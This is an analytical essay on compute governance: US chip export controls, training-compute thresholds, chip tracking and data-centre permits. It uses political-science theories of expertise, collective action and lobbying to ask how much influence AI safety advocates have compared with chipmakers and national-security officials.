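# Who shapes decisions on AI computing power, and what gives AI safety advocates influence

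## Which decisions are made about computing power, who makes them, and how influence is shown

Computing power, or compute, is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, most of them in large data centres. Since 2022 governments have used their control over those chips to influence who can build advanced AI and on what terms, a practice called compute governance. The United States requires licences to export the best chips to China. Some laws impose requirements on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Officials also want to know where exported chips end up and who rents them. Local authorities decide whether a data centre gets built.

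AI safety advocates are among the many groups that try to influence these decisions. They are researchers, organisations and campaigners who seek rules chiefly to prevent large-scale accidents, misuse or loss of control of advanced AI. Some of what they asked for has become policy, and there are competing explanations of why. They may have persuaded officials with research, or benefited from capable staff, money and contacts, or had broad public support. Or they may have succeeded only where chip companies, AI developers or national-security officials already wanted the same thing, in which case their own efforts made little difference. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who makes which decisions and what would count as evidence of influence.

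### Why regulators look at compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why a regulator would pick compute over the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone who obtains data or algorithms can copy and share them at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same time. Compute also strongly affects an AI system's performance, which improves fairly predictably as developers add more. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months. The price of computation fell much more slowly, so the growth came largely from developers buying more chips, which gives a regulator more to observe.

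Their case rests on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because a cluster for training a leading model has tens of thousands of chips, draws up to dozens of megawatts and fills a building as large as several football fields. Satellite images can usually show where the building is, but not which model is running inside it. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. The US government had no such option when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

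Third, computing power is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second, while nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. A government with power over any of these companies can affect AI development far outside its borders. The concentration also means that a compute rule often applies to a few very rich firms, which have strong reasons to oppose it.

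Sastry and colleagues also list objections to compute governance. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit goes out of date, and some narrow but dangerous models may need little compute. Licences could shut out small competitors and concentrate power. Export controls give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. None of these objections defeats the case for compute governance, but several are sound, and each has been used as an argument by some lobby.

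### Four kinds of decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Commerce can allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, as a Reuters report in The Standard explained in December 2026. But BIS works for the president, as the timeline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) illustrates. The Biden administration began requiring licences for certain advanced chips bound for China in 2022. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The following month, BIS issued the rule for reviewing those applications case by case.

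Under case-by-case review, officials make much of the decision through individual licences, which outsiders seldom see. The scale of the H200 approvals became public only in November 2026, when the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had yet shipped.

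Congress can overrule all this by statute. It usually does so through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Even then, one person can decide the outcome. Party leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the NDAA in December 2026 but still needed the consent of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

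A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a legal duty applies. President Biden set the first prominent American one by executive order in October 2023. Developers had to notify the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order also covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. A later president can revoke an executive order alone, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025. The European Union's legislature set its threshold in the AI Act. A general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and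 the European Commission can revise the number.

Chip tracking and remote access concern what happens after a chip is exported. For years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence for chips sent to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, more than a fixed amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's own measure. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote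 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

BIS signed this rule but announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. It also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to change that. Congress has not passed the bill, so a court may still have to decide whether BIS has this authority.

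It is not settled who is responsible for tracking exported AI chips. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check where the chips are. Before any law required tracking, Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that some cloud customers outside the United States would have to use its own location software.

Other levels of government handle permits for data centres. In the United States, a county or city usually decides how the land can be used. States regulate what electricity customers pay and can grant or withdraw tax breaks, and the local utility sets when and on what terms a site can connect to the grid. Few of the people involved would describe their job as AI policy. But a large data centre can cost several billion dollars and needs a great deal of power, so a refusal or a long wait for a connection affects how much compute exists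 and where.

### The actors and their interests

Safety advocates have different allies and opponents in each of these arenas. On exports, their most frequent allies are China hawks, the officials, legislators and analysts who want to restrict China's access to advanced technology on national-security grounds. The alliance is partial, because a hawk who wants the United States to stay ahead of China may see little point in a threshold that places new duties on American developers.

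Chipmakers want to sell to as many buyers as they can, and Nvidia long resisted tighter export controls. Cloud companies rent chips out, so remote-access rules require them to identify their customers and their customers' owners. AI developers have mixed interests, because compute thresholds bind them directly while export controls mostly hurt their Chinese competitors. A developer can therefore consistently support one kind of rule and lobby against another.

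Allied governments matter because China would need machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan to make its own advanced chips. Countries that host data centres also have some leverage. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. People who live near a proposed data centre tend to care about electricity bills, water, noise and land, whatever they think of advanced AI.

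Some actors belong to several of these groups. Anthropic develops leading models, buys compute on a very large scale, and argues for both safety rules and tight controls on chips to China, so its support for a given control could come from its safety views, its commercial interest or both. Research can also span groups. The 2024 paper on compute governance should not be classed as the work of industry or safety advocates alone, because five of the nineteen people who wrote it listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and others came from universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

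### Numbers, arguments and organisation

People usually explain why a group got its way by pointing to three resources: numbers, arguments and organisation. Numbers are people who will vote, sign, protest or withhold their work. Arguments are research and expert advice, such as a method for estimating training compute or a former official's explanation of how chips escape a rule. Organisation is the staff, money, access and alliances that allow a group to have an adviser present when a committee edits its text.

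Political scientists have tested a similar division. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union*, reviewed by Voltolini (2013), treats lobbying as an exchange. EU institutions need information, citizen support and economic power, and the groups that supply them expect access to policy-making in return. Klüver examined 56 policy issues and more than 2,500 interest groups. Information corresponds to arguments and citizen support to numbers, but economic power does not correspond closely to organisation. A company can have influence without employing any lobbyists if a government depends on its investment or products. Safety groups can hire staff, but they have almost none of this structural power because they have no chips to withhold.

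Voltolini doubts that the three goods are distinct, because evidence of citizen support is also information to a politician. The worry is fair. An opinion poll on AI, for example, involves all three, since an organisation pays for it, the respondents show how much support there is, and whoever writes the policy brief turns the result into an argument. One way to separate them is to imagine the same poll with the opposite answers. If a legislator would then have voted the other way, citizen support influenced the vote.

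Influence is also harder to attribute when groups are allied. *Co-operation as currency*, a survey study of lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries, found that groups which actively work together on an issue have more success, and that some of the effect of a group's own money comes through this co-operation. Klüver defines coalitions more broadly, counting everyone with the same goal as one coalition even if they have never spoken to each other. This is a sensible way to find out which side won, but it cannot identify which member of that side mattered. That is the question in dispute when safety advocates and China hawks both want a chip rule.

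### How to tell who had influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) adopts a definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, so a match between the two is not enough to show influence. Groups can lobby officials directly, campaign among the public, help to choose who holds office or benefit from structural power, and hardly any method of measuring influence covers all of these channels. Opponents also lobby, and a group that loses on one issue may still have influenced the law. For example, a chipmaker that loses a fight over location tracking may have prevented a requirement that officials be able to switch chips off remotely, but nobody keeps a record of clauses that never appeared. When a bill passes with hardly any lobbying, interest groups may have had no influence on it, or they may have shaped it so early that they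 had nothing left to ask for.

Preference attainment is the measure on which researchers have lately converged, according to Vannoni (2026), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*. It compares what a group asked for with what it got. In one version that Dür describes, from work by Schneider and Baltz on 15 European Commission proposals, the score is

|P − D₀| − |P − D₁|

where P is the group's preferred position, D₀ the decision-maker's starting position and D₁ the final one. A positive score means that the decision moved towards the group. Klüver estimated such positions by computer, from the frequency of words in the Commission's first proposal, the final text and the groups' own submissions. The method works across many cases and registers influence even when all the lobbying took place in private.

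It also gives too much credit, since a group can get what it wants for reasons unrelated to the group. A simpler variant, which measures only who ended up closest to the outcome, gives too little credit when demands are extreme. An organisation that calls for a halt to all large training runs and gets a reporting duty is still far from the outcome, even if the duty would not exist without that organisation. Researchers also need to date the preferences they record. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies, and Senator Jim Banks replied that Nvidia had lobbied hard against his 2025 bill to give those companies priority access to them. Anyone who recorded Nvidia's position only after the hearing would have taken the company for a supporter.

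Process tracing means following documents, meetings and drafts step by step from a proposal to a decision. Dür gives the example of Maria Green Cowles, who argued that a club of large companies, the European Round Table of Industrialists, helped to bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. Her evidence was the group's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. The method errs in the opposite direction from preference attainment, because if one link is missing, such as a meeting that left no record, a strict researcher will conclude that nothing happened.

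Citations in official documents can also overstate a group's influence. US agencies ask for public comments on proposed rules and often cite them afterwards. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text. According to that study, agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. A citation therefore shows that somebody read a safety organisation's submission, but it is little evidence that the submission changed the rule. The number of comments seems to matter even less. Tran and colleagues left mass-comment campaigns out of their own data on AI policy because earlier research had found that they have little measurable influence on final rules.

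The order of events can show who could not have influenced a decision. For example, BIS put its remote-access rule into force on the day of publication in November 2026 and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so those comments cannot have shaped the current text, though they may shape a revision. Whoever did shape it had to reach the government earlier, and through an office other than BIS, so a researcher who looked only at meetings with BIS would miss them. The rule also exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or posts. Such a narrow exemption is a useful lead, because a letter or meeting note may use the same phrase and help show who suggested it.

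The third approach is to ask people who was influential. Reputation surveys are cheap and can pick up private lobbying, but they measure perceived influence. Dür notes that campaigning organisations and business lobbyists each complain about the other's power over European trade policy. *Co-operation as currency* uses this kind of measure, so it shows only that groups in active coalitions are thought to have more influence. Safety organisations with donors to satisfy have a motive to claim credit, and officials like to say that nobody influenced them.

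Whatever the method, showing that a group had influence means estimating what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they look for indirect evidence. Influence is less likely if officials had drafted the measure before the group first proposed it, or if the measure's supporters had votes to spare. If an earlier version failed when the group was absent, that suggests the group did matter. Dür recommends using several methods together, because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. This helps, although he concedes that it is unclear what to do when the methods disagree.

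### One rule, two groups that wanted it

Suppose that a safety organisation and a group of China hawks both ask Congress to require location checks on exported AI chips, while a chipmakers' association objects. Congress passes the requirement. The first committee draft gave companies 12 months to comply and the final law gives them 6. All the numbers here are invented. For the requirement itself, 0 stands for no tracking and 1 for tracking, and the formula above gives these scores:

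| Group | Wanted tracking? | Score | Deadline it wanted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety organisation | Yes | +1 | 6 months | +6 |
| China hawks | Yes | +1 | 12 months | −6 |
| Chipmakers' association | No | −1 | 24 months | −6 |

The two allies, the hawks and the safety organisation, have identical scores on the requirement, and a larger sample of similar laws would not distinguish their influence. Their disagreement over the deadline does. The hawks feared that a rushed mechanism would be easy to defeat, and the final text moved away from their position and towards the safety organisation's.

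Dates can help show whether the safety organisation caused the change. For example, the six-month deadline might first appear in a committee draft of 10 March. If on 2 March the organisation sent the committee a memo proposing six months, and the draft repeats its wording, the case for influence is fairly good. If it sent the memo on 20 March, it was supporting someone else's idea. The organisation's influence also depends on what would have happened without it. If the hawks had enough votes for tracking all along, the organisation can take credit for shortening the deadline by six months, but not for the law. If their bill had failed the year before because nobody could say how tracking would work, and it passed once the organisation's engineers had demonstrated a method, the organisation can take much more credit, and its influence came through argument.

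Changes to the Chip Security Act may show industry influence. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 with the version of May 2025. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the comparison is easy to check. The later version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, while the earlier one set shorter deadlines. The later version also lists "periodic" audits as one way to comply. Rehman would prefer random audits, as in nuclear inspections, so that nobody has time to move the chips. Rehman attributes the longer deadlines to industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, but says this is an assumption. A letter from the association asking for more time, dated between the two versions, would strongly support that explanation. If the longer deadlines appeared in a draft from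 before the association asked for them, something else must have led to the change, perhaps doubts among Commerce officials that they could meet the original dates.

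## The view that research and expert advice decide

Few legislators have a view on whether a legal duty should start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations, even if they are for or against regulating AI in general. The choice matters because the higher threshold exempts every model between the two. Someone has to explain to legislators what the numbers mean, which models each would cover and how soon better algorithms would make them obsolete. Few people can do this, and whoever does it first has a good chance of getting the number they propose into the rule.

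So a small group without much money or many voters may be able to shape policy, provided the problem is new and technical enough that officials need help. Officials facing an unfamiliar technology need more than facts, because they may not know which policy would serve their own country or agency. An adviser who explains the problem also helps them work out what they want, which they must know before they can bargain with lobbyists over it.

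### How experts get from a question to a rule

The best-known account of this process is by the political scientist Peter Haas, in *Introduction* (1992), which opened a journal issue on expert networks and international agreements. He calls such a network an epistemic community. Its members are professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy-makers can use. They share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and a policy project. They don't have to be natural scientists. Economists of one school can qualify, but the profession as a whole does not, because it has no common policy aim.

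The process begins with uncertainty. Decision-makers often do not notice how little they understand until a crisis or a failed policy disrupts their routines. A scientific finding that reaches the news can have the same effect, so experts sometimes create the demand for their own advice. Uncertainty also weakens the usual influences on a decision, because leaders can't tell who their allies will be or which course would help them stay in power, and standard procedures may stop working.

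Officials then need the data interpreted, because they want to know how something works and what would follow from each course of action. Experts who explain this also point out winners and losers, warn of side effects and dismiss some options as unworkable, so politicians choose from a shorter list. For example, an analyst who persuades an agency that it can count chips but not talent has steered it towards a hardware rule, even if the agency still decides which one.

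Haas calls the last step institutionalisation. Members of the network take posts in ministries, regulators and advisory bodies. Fellowship programmes now help AI researchers do this in Washington. Once the network's ideas are in the rules, they tend to stay there, because organisations seldom reconsider past choices without a new crisis. Haas mentions Norway's oil ministry, which took safety regulations it had used for tankers and applied them to offshore rigs in the 1970s. A unit for measuring chips could similarly stay in use after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply.

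*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) summarises several cases from the journal issue. In one, specialists persuaded governments to include services such as banking in world trade talks. Governments had not previously discussed services as trade and thought liberalising them was risky. The specialists' influence faded once governments accepted the idea.

Another example is the American arms-control experts behind the 1972 treaty limiting ballistic missile defences. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) describes them as several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. That is encouraging for safety advocates, who often support chip rules alongside national-security analysts with different fears. But a network with many factions is hard to distinguish from an ordinary political coalition.

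Haas separates experts from lobbyists by how they respond to evidence. If new evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. During the ozone layer dispute, atmospheric scientists who worked for companies kept to their scientific beliefs even though these went against their employers' immediate economic needs.

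The same test would work for compute. If researchers showed that training compute no longer predicted what a model could do, anyone who supported a threshold because of that relationship should stop supporting it. An organisation that kept asking for the same threshold but gave new reasons would look more like a lobby. Many safety organisations are probably part research body and part lobby, since their staff do research but their donors pay for a particular kind of policy.

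### When experts should lose

Haas accepts that his theory has limits. Even a technical decision usually determines who benefits and who bears the burden. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided, politicians tend to decide on political grounds. Older studies found that scientists had, at best, a slight and short-lived influence on American policy. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the 1992 issue, found that experts on the postwar economic settlement could agree only in areas away from what Haas calls "the political whirl".

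Chip exports now meet most of these conditions for failure. Large sales depend on export decisions, and companies can estimate what a refusal would cost them. Experts also disagree about the effects of controls. Some analysts think controls slow China's AI developers, and others think they speed up China's chip industry.

Even where researchers agree, politicians may not hear the same research. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cited largely different scientific literatures, with only 5% of the papers cited by both sides. The Biden and Trump administrations both asked for evidence, but neither trusted the other's judgement of what counts. A 2021 Biden memorandum told agencies to base decisions on the best available evidence. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2025 and issued its own order on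 "gold standard science".

Cross collects objections from critics who think Haas conceded too little. David Toke argued that governments may know better than outside experts how to handle a crisis. Ronald Krebs asked whether experts simply serve their own careers or their country's strategic interests. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argued that experts get results only by joining political coalitions and bargaining like everyone else.

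The objection about coalitions is the most damaging for safety advocates, because their usual partners on exports are China hawks. If the hawks had the power to pass a rule anyway, the research may only have given them a respectable reason for it. Haas himself says that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a choice they have already made, and to share the blame if it fails. He adds that experts consulted for these reasons can still move policy towards goals the leaders did not start with.

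In reply to the critics, Cross hypothesises that expert communities vary in strength and that the cohesive ones should have more influence. She wants others to test this. She also summarises earlier findings on when experts persuade. They do better when they have access to all the top decision-makers and good quantitative data, when their rivals are disorganised, and when their proposals fit an institution's existing norms. They are less likely to succeed when economic costs are high or when other experts offer conflicting evidence. A sudden security threat makes governments more likely to consult security experts, which for chips may favour analysts of China over analysts of AI accidents.

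Findings conflict on whether public attention helps experts influence policy. Cross's summary includes a finding that experts are more persuasive when an issue is both uncertain and politically prominent. Haas, however, cites studies in which co-operation between officials of different countries weakened as an issue became more prominent. Both could be right at different stages, since attention may first lead officials to ask for advice and then bring in groups with more votes and money. This explanation fits Anthony Zito's conclusion, from his study of European acid-rain policy, that experts have their best chance early, before anyone knows what a change would cost.

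### What Belfield expected in 2020

Most of this theory predates modern AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied it to the researchers, students, campaigners and technology workers who had tried to influence AI between 2013 and 2019. They campaigned on autonomous weapons, ethics and safety, and the conduct of their own employers, but not on compute rules. Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he was assessing his own community.

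He used two frameworks. The first was the epistemic community, with five conditions for success taken from Cross:

- the issue is uncertain and salient;
- the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them;
- good data exist, and the experts' aims fit existing norms;
- the experts get involved early, or in a technical phase;
- they are credible and more united than their rivals.

Belfield thought that the AI community broadly met all five. Its 2015 campaign, for example, had helped set the terms for later debates on safe and beneficial AI. He expected access to continue and data to improve, but he also expected the issue to become less new and more political, and the terms of debate to become more fixed. He thought the community's opportunity for influence might shrink but was unlikely to disappear, because technical breakthroughs would keep creating new policy problems. He did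 not predict whether the community would stay united.

Belfield's second framework was worker bargaining, in which employees have power if a disagreement harms their employer more than it harms them. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Defense Department AI project. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. Belfield argued that AI workers were strong because their skills were scarce, their companies' products needed constant maintenance, and many of those companies depended on public goodwill. AI workers were also willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few AI workers belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield expected universities to train more AI specialists,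 which would weaken each worker's position unless demand grew as fast, and he could not say whether it would.

By late 2026 the issue had become more political, as he had forecast. The president himself announced a chip sale, party leaders negotiated over chip clauses in the defence bill, and Nvidia's chief executive answered senators' questions. New technical problems have also kept arising, such as how to locate an exported chip or measure the computing capacity that a foreign data centre rents out.

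The forecast about access was only partly right. Agencies still ask for advice on AI, but the end of President Biden's reporting threshold showed that good relations with one administration do not protect a rule under the next. In practice, access depends on particular officials staying in their jobs, though Belfield treated it as something the community had.

His question about unity is still open. According to Tran and colleagues, AI has no single body that could form an expert consensus. They also cite a 2025 paper which argues that technical claims about AI safety can divert oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. Researchers who believe that are unlikely to ally with safety advocates. The forecast that the window would not close is also fairly easy to confirm, since one successful memo a year would be enough.

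Worker bargaining is less useful for explaining compute rules. In an appendix, Belfield describes employees as veto players, whose consent is necessary for any change. A veto can stop a company from starting a military project, but safety advocates mostly want governments to adopt new rules. A strike at an AI developer gives BIS no obvious reason to write one. Belfield also counts only other people as possible replacements for AI workers. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, workers could lose bargaining power even if the number of specialists stays small.

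### What commenters give regulators

Public comments to US agencies show who supplies the agencies with evidence. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of what these comments cite. They took 40 federal dockets on AI from ten agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information, and each of the 40 had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. The team excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with duplicates and supplementary files, which left 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations, then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

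| Commenter | All sources cited (business = 1) | Research articles cited (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In comments of typical length, businesses cited about four sources and universities nearly ten. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than individual companies did, so companies may be relying on them to cite such sources. Tran and colleagues found little support in the data for the fear that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, by overwhelming them with technical material.

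That is reasonable, but counting citations misses much of what a company knows. A chipmaker can tell an agency that a tracking feature would take 18 months to build without having a published paper to cite. Businesses were also the largest group, with 709 of the 2,664 comments, so a low rate per comment doesn't mean they supplied little in total.

The team also calls civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning advisers who broaden the choices open to officials, because these groups cite every kind of source more often than businesses do. That doesn't follow, because an organisation can cite many kinds of source in support of a single demand, and the team did not record what commenters were asking for. Some groups also rely heavily on their own work. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own organisation, and 13 of them were civil society organisations. About 42%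 of citations to research articles were to preprints, which no journal or conference had yet reviewed.

The study measures what regulators received rather than what changed their rules, and many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Its search terms included "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model" but nothing about chips, exports or data centres, so it may also have missed some decisions on compute.

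Tran and colleagues review earlier research that did look at final rules, mostly outside AI. Studies from 1998 and 2002 found little evidence that businesses had disproportionate influence. With more data, Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues later found that agencies do respond to comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have more influence than others. Other studies used computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules, and found at best a weak link between what commenters asked for and what the rules contained.

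Nothing in this review suggests that universities influence decisions the most, although they should if cited evidence decided outcomes. Agencies may care about a different kind of evidence. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A company can often supply both from its own operations without citing anyone.

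These results count against the simple version of the view, that the side with more research wins. They are weaker evidence against Haas, whose theory is about new problems, because an agency that has regulated an industry for decades has less need for outsiders to explain it. Comments on a proposed rule also arrive after officials have defined the problem and chosen an approach. A request for information can come before any draft, when experts should matter most. A study that separated these two kinds of docket and followed each to its outcome would be a much better test.

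### Where this view expects advocates to succeed

If research and expert advice decide, safety advocates should do best on technical decisions that few outsiders notice and that executive branch officials can make without a vote in Congress, such as the level of a reporting threshold or the unit in which an export rule measures a chip. The 2022 export controls and the 2023 reporting threshold are therefore the best places to look for expert influence. Advocates should do worse once companies have worked out what a rule would cost them, and worse still when members of Congress have to take sides in public.

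Haas recommends tracing the network's contacts with officials, identifying the options that officials dropped as a result, and comparing governments that had such a network with those that did not. For compute, the strongest evidence would be a policy detail that researchers had proposed and neither China hawks nor companies had asked for.

The view is less clear about whether such successes last. Haas expects ideas to persist once officials have built them into rules and routines. But a little-noticed rule has few defenders when a new president takes office.

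## The view that organisation and money decide

Universities fill their comments to US agencies with research, yet nothing suggests that they influence final rules more than other commenters do. People who think organisation and money decide attribute this to what happens after a comment is sent. A university usually moves on, while a company or a well-funded campaign pays someone to call the agency, find out which paragraph is still undecided and quickly offer new wording. On this view, good arguments are easy to find, and each side of most disputes has some, but few groups have a person whose job is to take them to the right office while the text can still change.

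Timing matters especially for compute rules because so much of the bargaining is private. One clause was softened before congressional leaders agreed to put three chip bills into the December 2026 defence package. According to Eastland, an earlier version would have banned toolmakers such as ASML from servicing restricted machines, while the later one let them do so with US permission. The package was not yet public, so a group with nobody in Washington would have learned of the change too late to object.

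### Why a few companies organise more easily than millions of people

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of who gets organised in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law that helps a whole group also helps the members who did nothing to get it passed, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. Suppose the law is worth V to the group, one member would receive a fraction F of that, and the campaign costs C. The member will pay for the whole campaign alone only if

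F × V > C

In an invented example, a safety rule is worth $10 to each of 300 million Americans, or $3 billion in total, and a campaign for it costs $5 million. Two cents from everyone would cover the cost, but no single contribution of two cents makes any difference, and people who give nothing would get the same rule. A different rule would cost chipmakers $1 billion, and one company has 90% of the market, much as Nvidia does in data centres. That company would lose $900 million, so it will pay $5 million to stop the rule even if its competitors contribute nothing.

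Olson argued that large groups can overcome the problem if they can compel people to join, as some unions do, or offer something that only members get, such as insurance or a professional journal. Safety organisations can do little of either. A rich donor who cares enough about the result can pay the whole cost alone, as the dominant chipmaker does. Olson conceded that his theory explained economic groups better than charitable and ideological ones, whose supporters may give without expecting anything back. Even so, his logic suggests that safety advocacy will depend on a few wealthy patrons, as it has so far.

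### Nvidia's five million dollars

Senator Banks complained in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his 2025 bill on priority access to chips and had hired dozens of lobbyists. Eastland reported that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less-advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026. The $5 million is about 0.2% of that.

The comparison is loose because the two figures are a year apart, sales are not profit, and the bill targeted better chips. But it shows how cheap lobbying is for a company with this much at stake. At that quarter's rate, annual sales would be $9.6 billion. If only a tenth of that were profit, a $5 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of keeping the market for one year by about half a percentage point.

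Banks's figure is close to everything Nvidia reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One, gives the total for all issues as $4.95 million, up from $640,000 in 2024. Nvidia had reported spending $940,000 by the end of March, according to Quiver Quantitative, a financial data service, and about $1.6 million by the end of June, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying reports. Banks did not introduce his bill until August, so at most about $3.4 million was spent in the half-year when the bill appeared, and some of that paid for other work. The report for the last quarter, as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, also lists the Chip Security Act, energy, quantum computing and workforce development.

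The exact sum spent against the bill is unknown, because companies do not break down their lobbying costs by bill. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives a higher total for 2025, $6 million, possibly because it includes reports from outside firms. Banks's "dozens" of lobbyists would also have to include outside firms, since Nvidia (2026) listed only five in-house lobbyists in its report for the first quarter of 2026. Four of the five had worked in government, one of them as legislative director to Michael McCaul, who chaired the House committee responsible for export controls.

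The same report lists the Treasury and the National Security Council among the offices that Nvidia lobbied. Months later, in the same year, these two offices directed BIS to issue the remote-access rule. Nvidia may have won changes to the text, but it did not prevent the rule.

Some large companies opposed Nvidia in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon, two of its largest customers, supported the Banks bill, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Microsoft spent $10.1 million on federal lobbying that year, according to Issue One, and Amazon spent $17.89 million, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Together they spent more than five times as much as Nvidia on lobbying across all issues, but Congress dropped the bill. Nvidia had the White House's support and only needed Congress to leave the law unchanged.

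### Richer sides win about half the time

That result fits the findings of *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of who wins in Washington. Earlier research often looked at famous fights or at bills that came to a vote. The team instead sampled organisations from lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, worked out who was on each side, and followed every issue for about four years.

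Money hardly predicted the results. The team compared each organisation's success with its lobbying budget, campaign donations, membership and the number of former officials it employed, and none of the correlations reached 0.10. Because organisations work in alliances, the team also compared whole sides. The side with the larger lobbying budget got what it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so on 47%, neither of which is distinguishable from chance.

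The existing policy had a much clearer advantage. After four years, policy had not changed on about six issues in ten. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. A group that only had to defend current law therefore started well ahead, as Nvidia did in 2025.

Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless. When one side mobilises, its rivals do too, and their resources partly cancel out. Rich and poor groups often join the same side and win or lose together, which makes a strong correlation between wealth and success nearly impossible. Current law may also reflect lobbying paid for decades ago, and some issues never come up because nobody can afford to raise them. A Cato Institute review of the book sums up its view as being that money lets a group compete but does not guarantee that it wins.

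The study also has weaknesses as a guide to decisions on compute. It measured an organisation's whole lobbying budget, which can be a poor measure of its effort on one bill, as the Nvidia reports show. It probably undercounted issues that only an agency handled, and BIS decides many questions about chips without Congress. Still, anyone who claims that the bigger budget wins has to explain the study's results.

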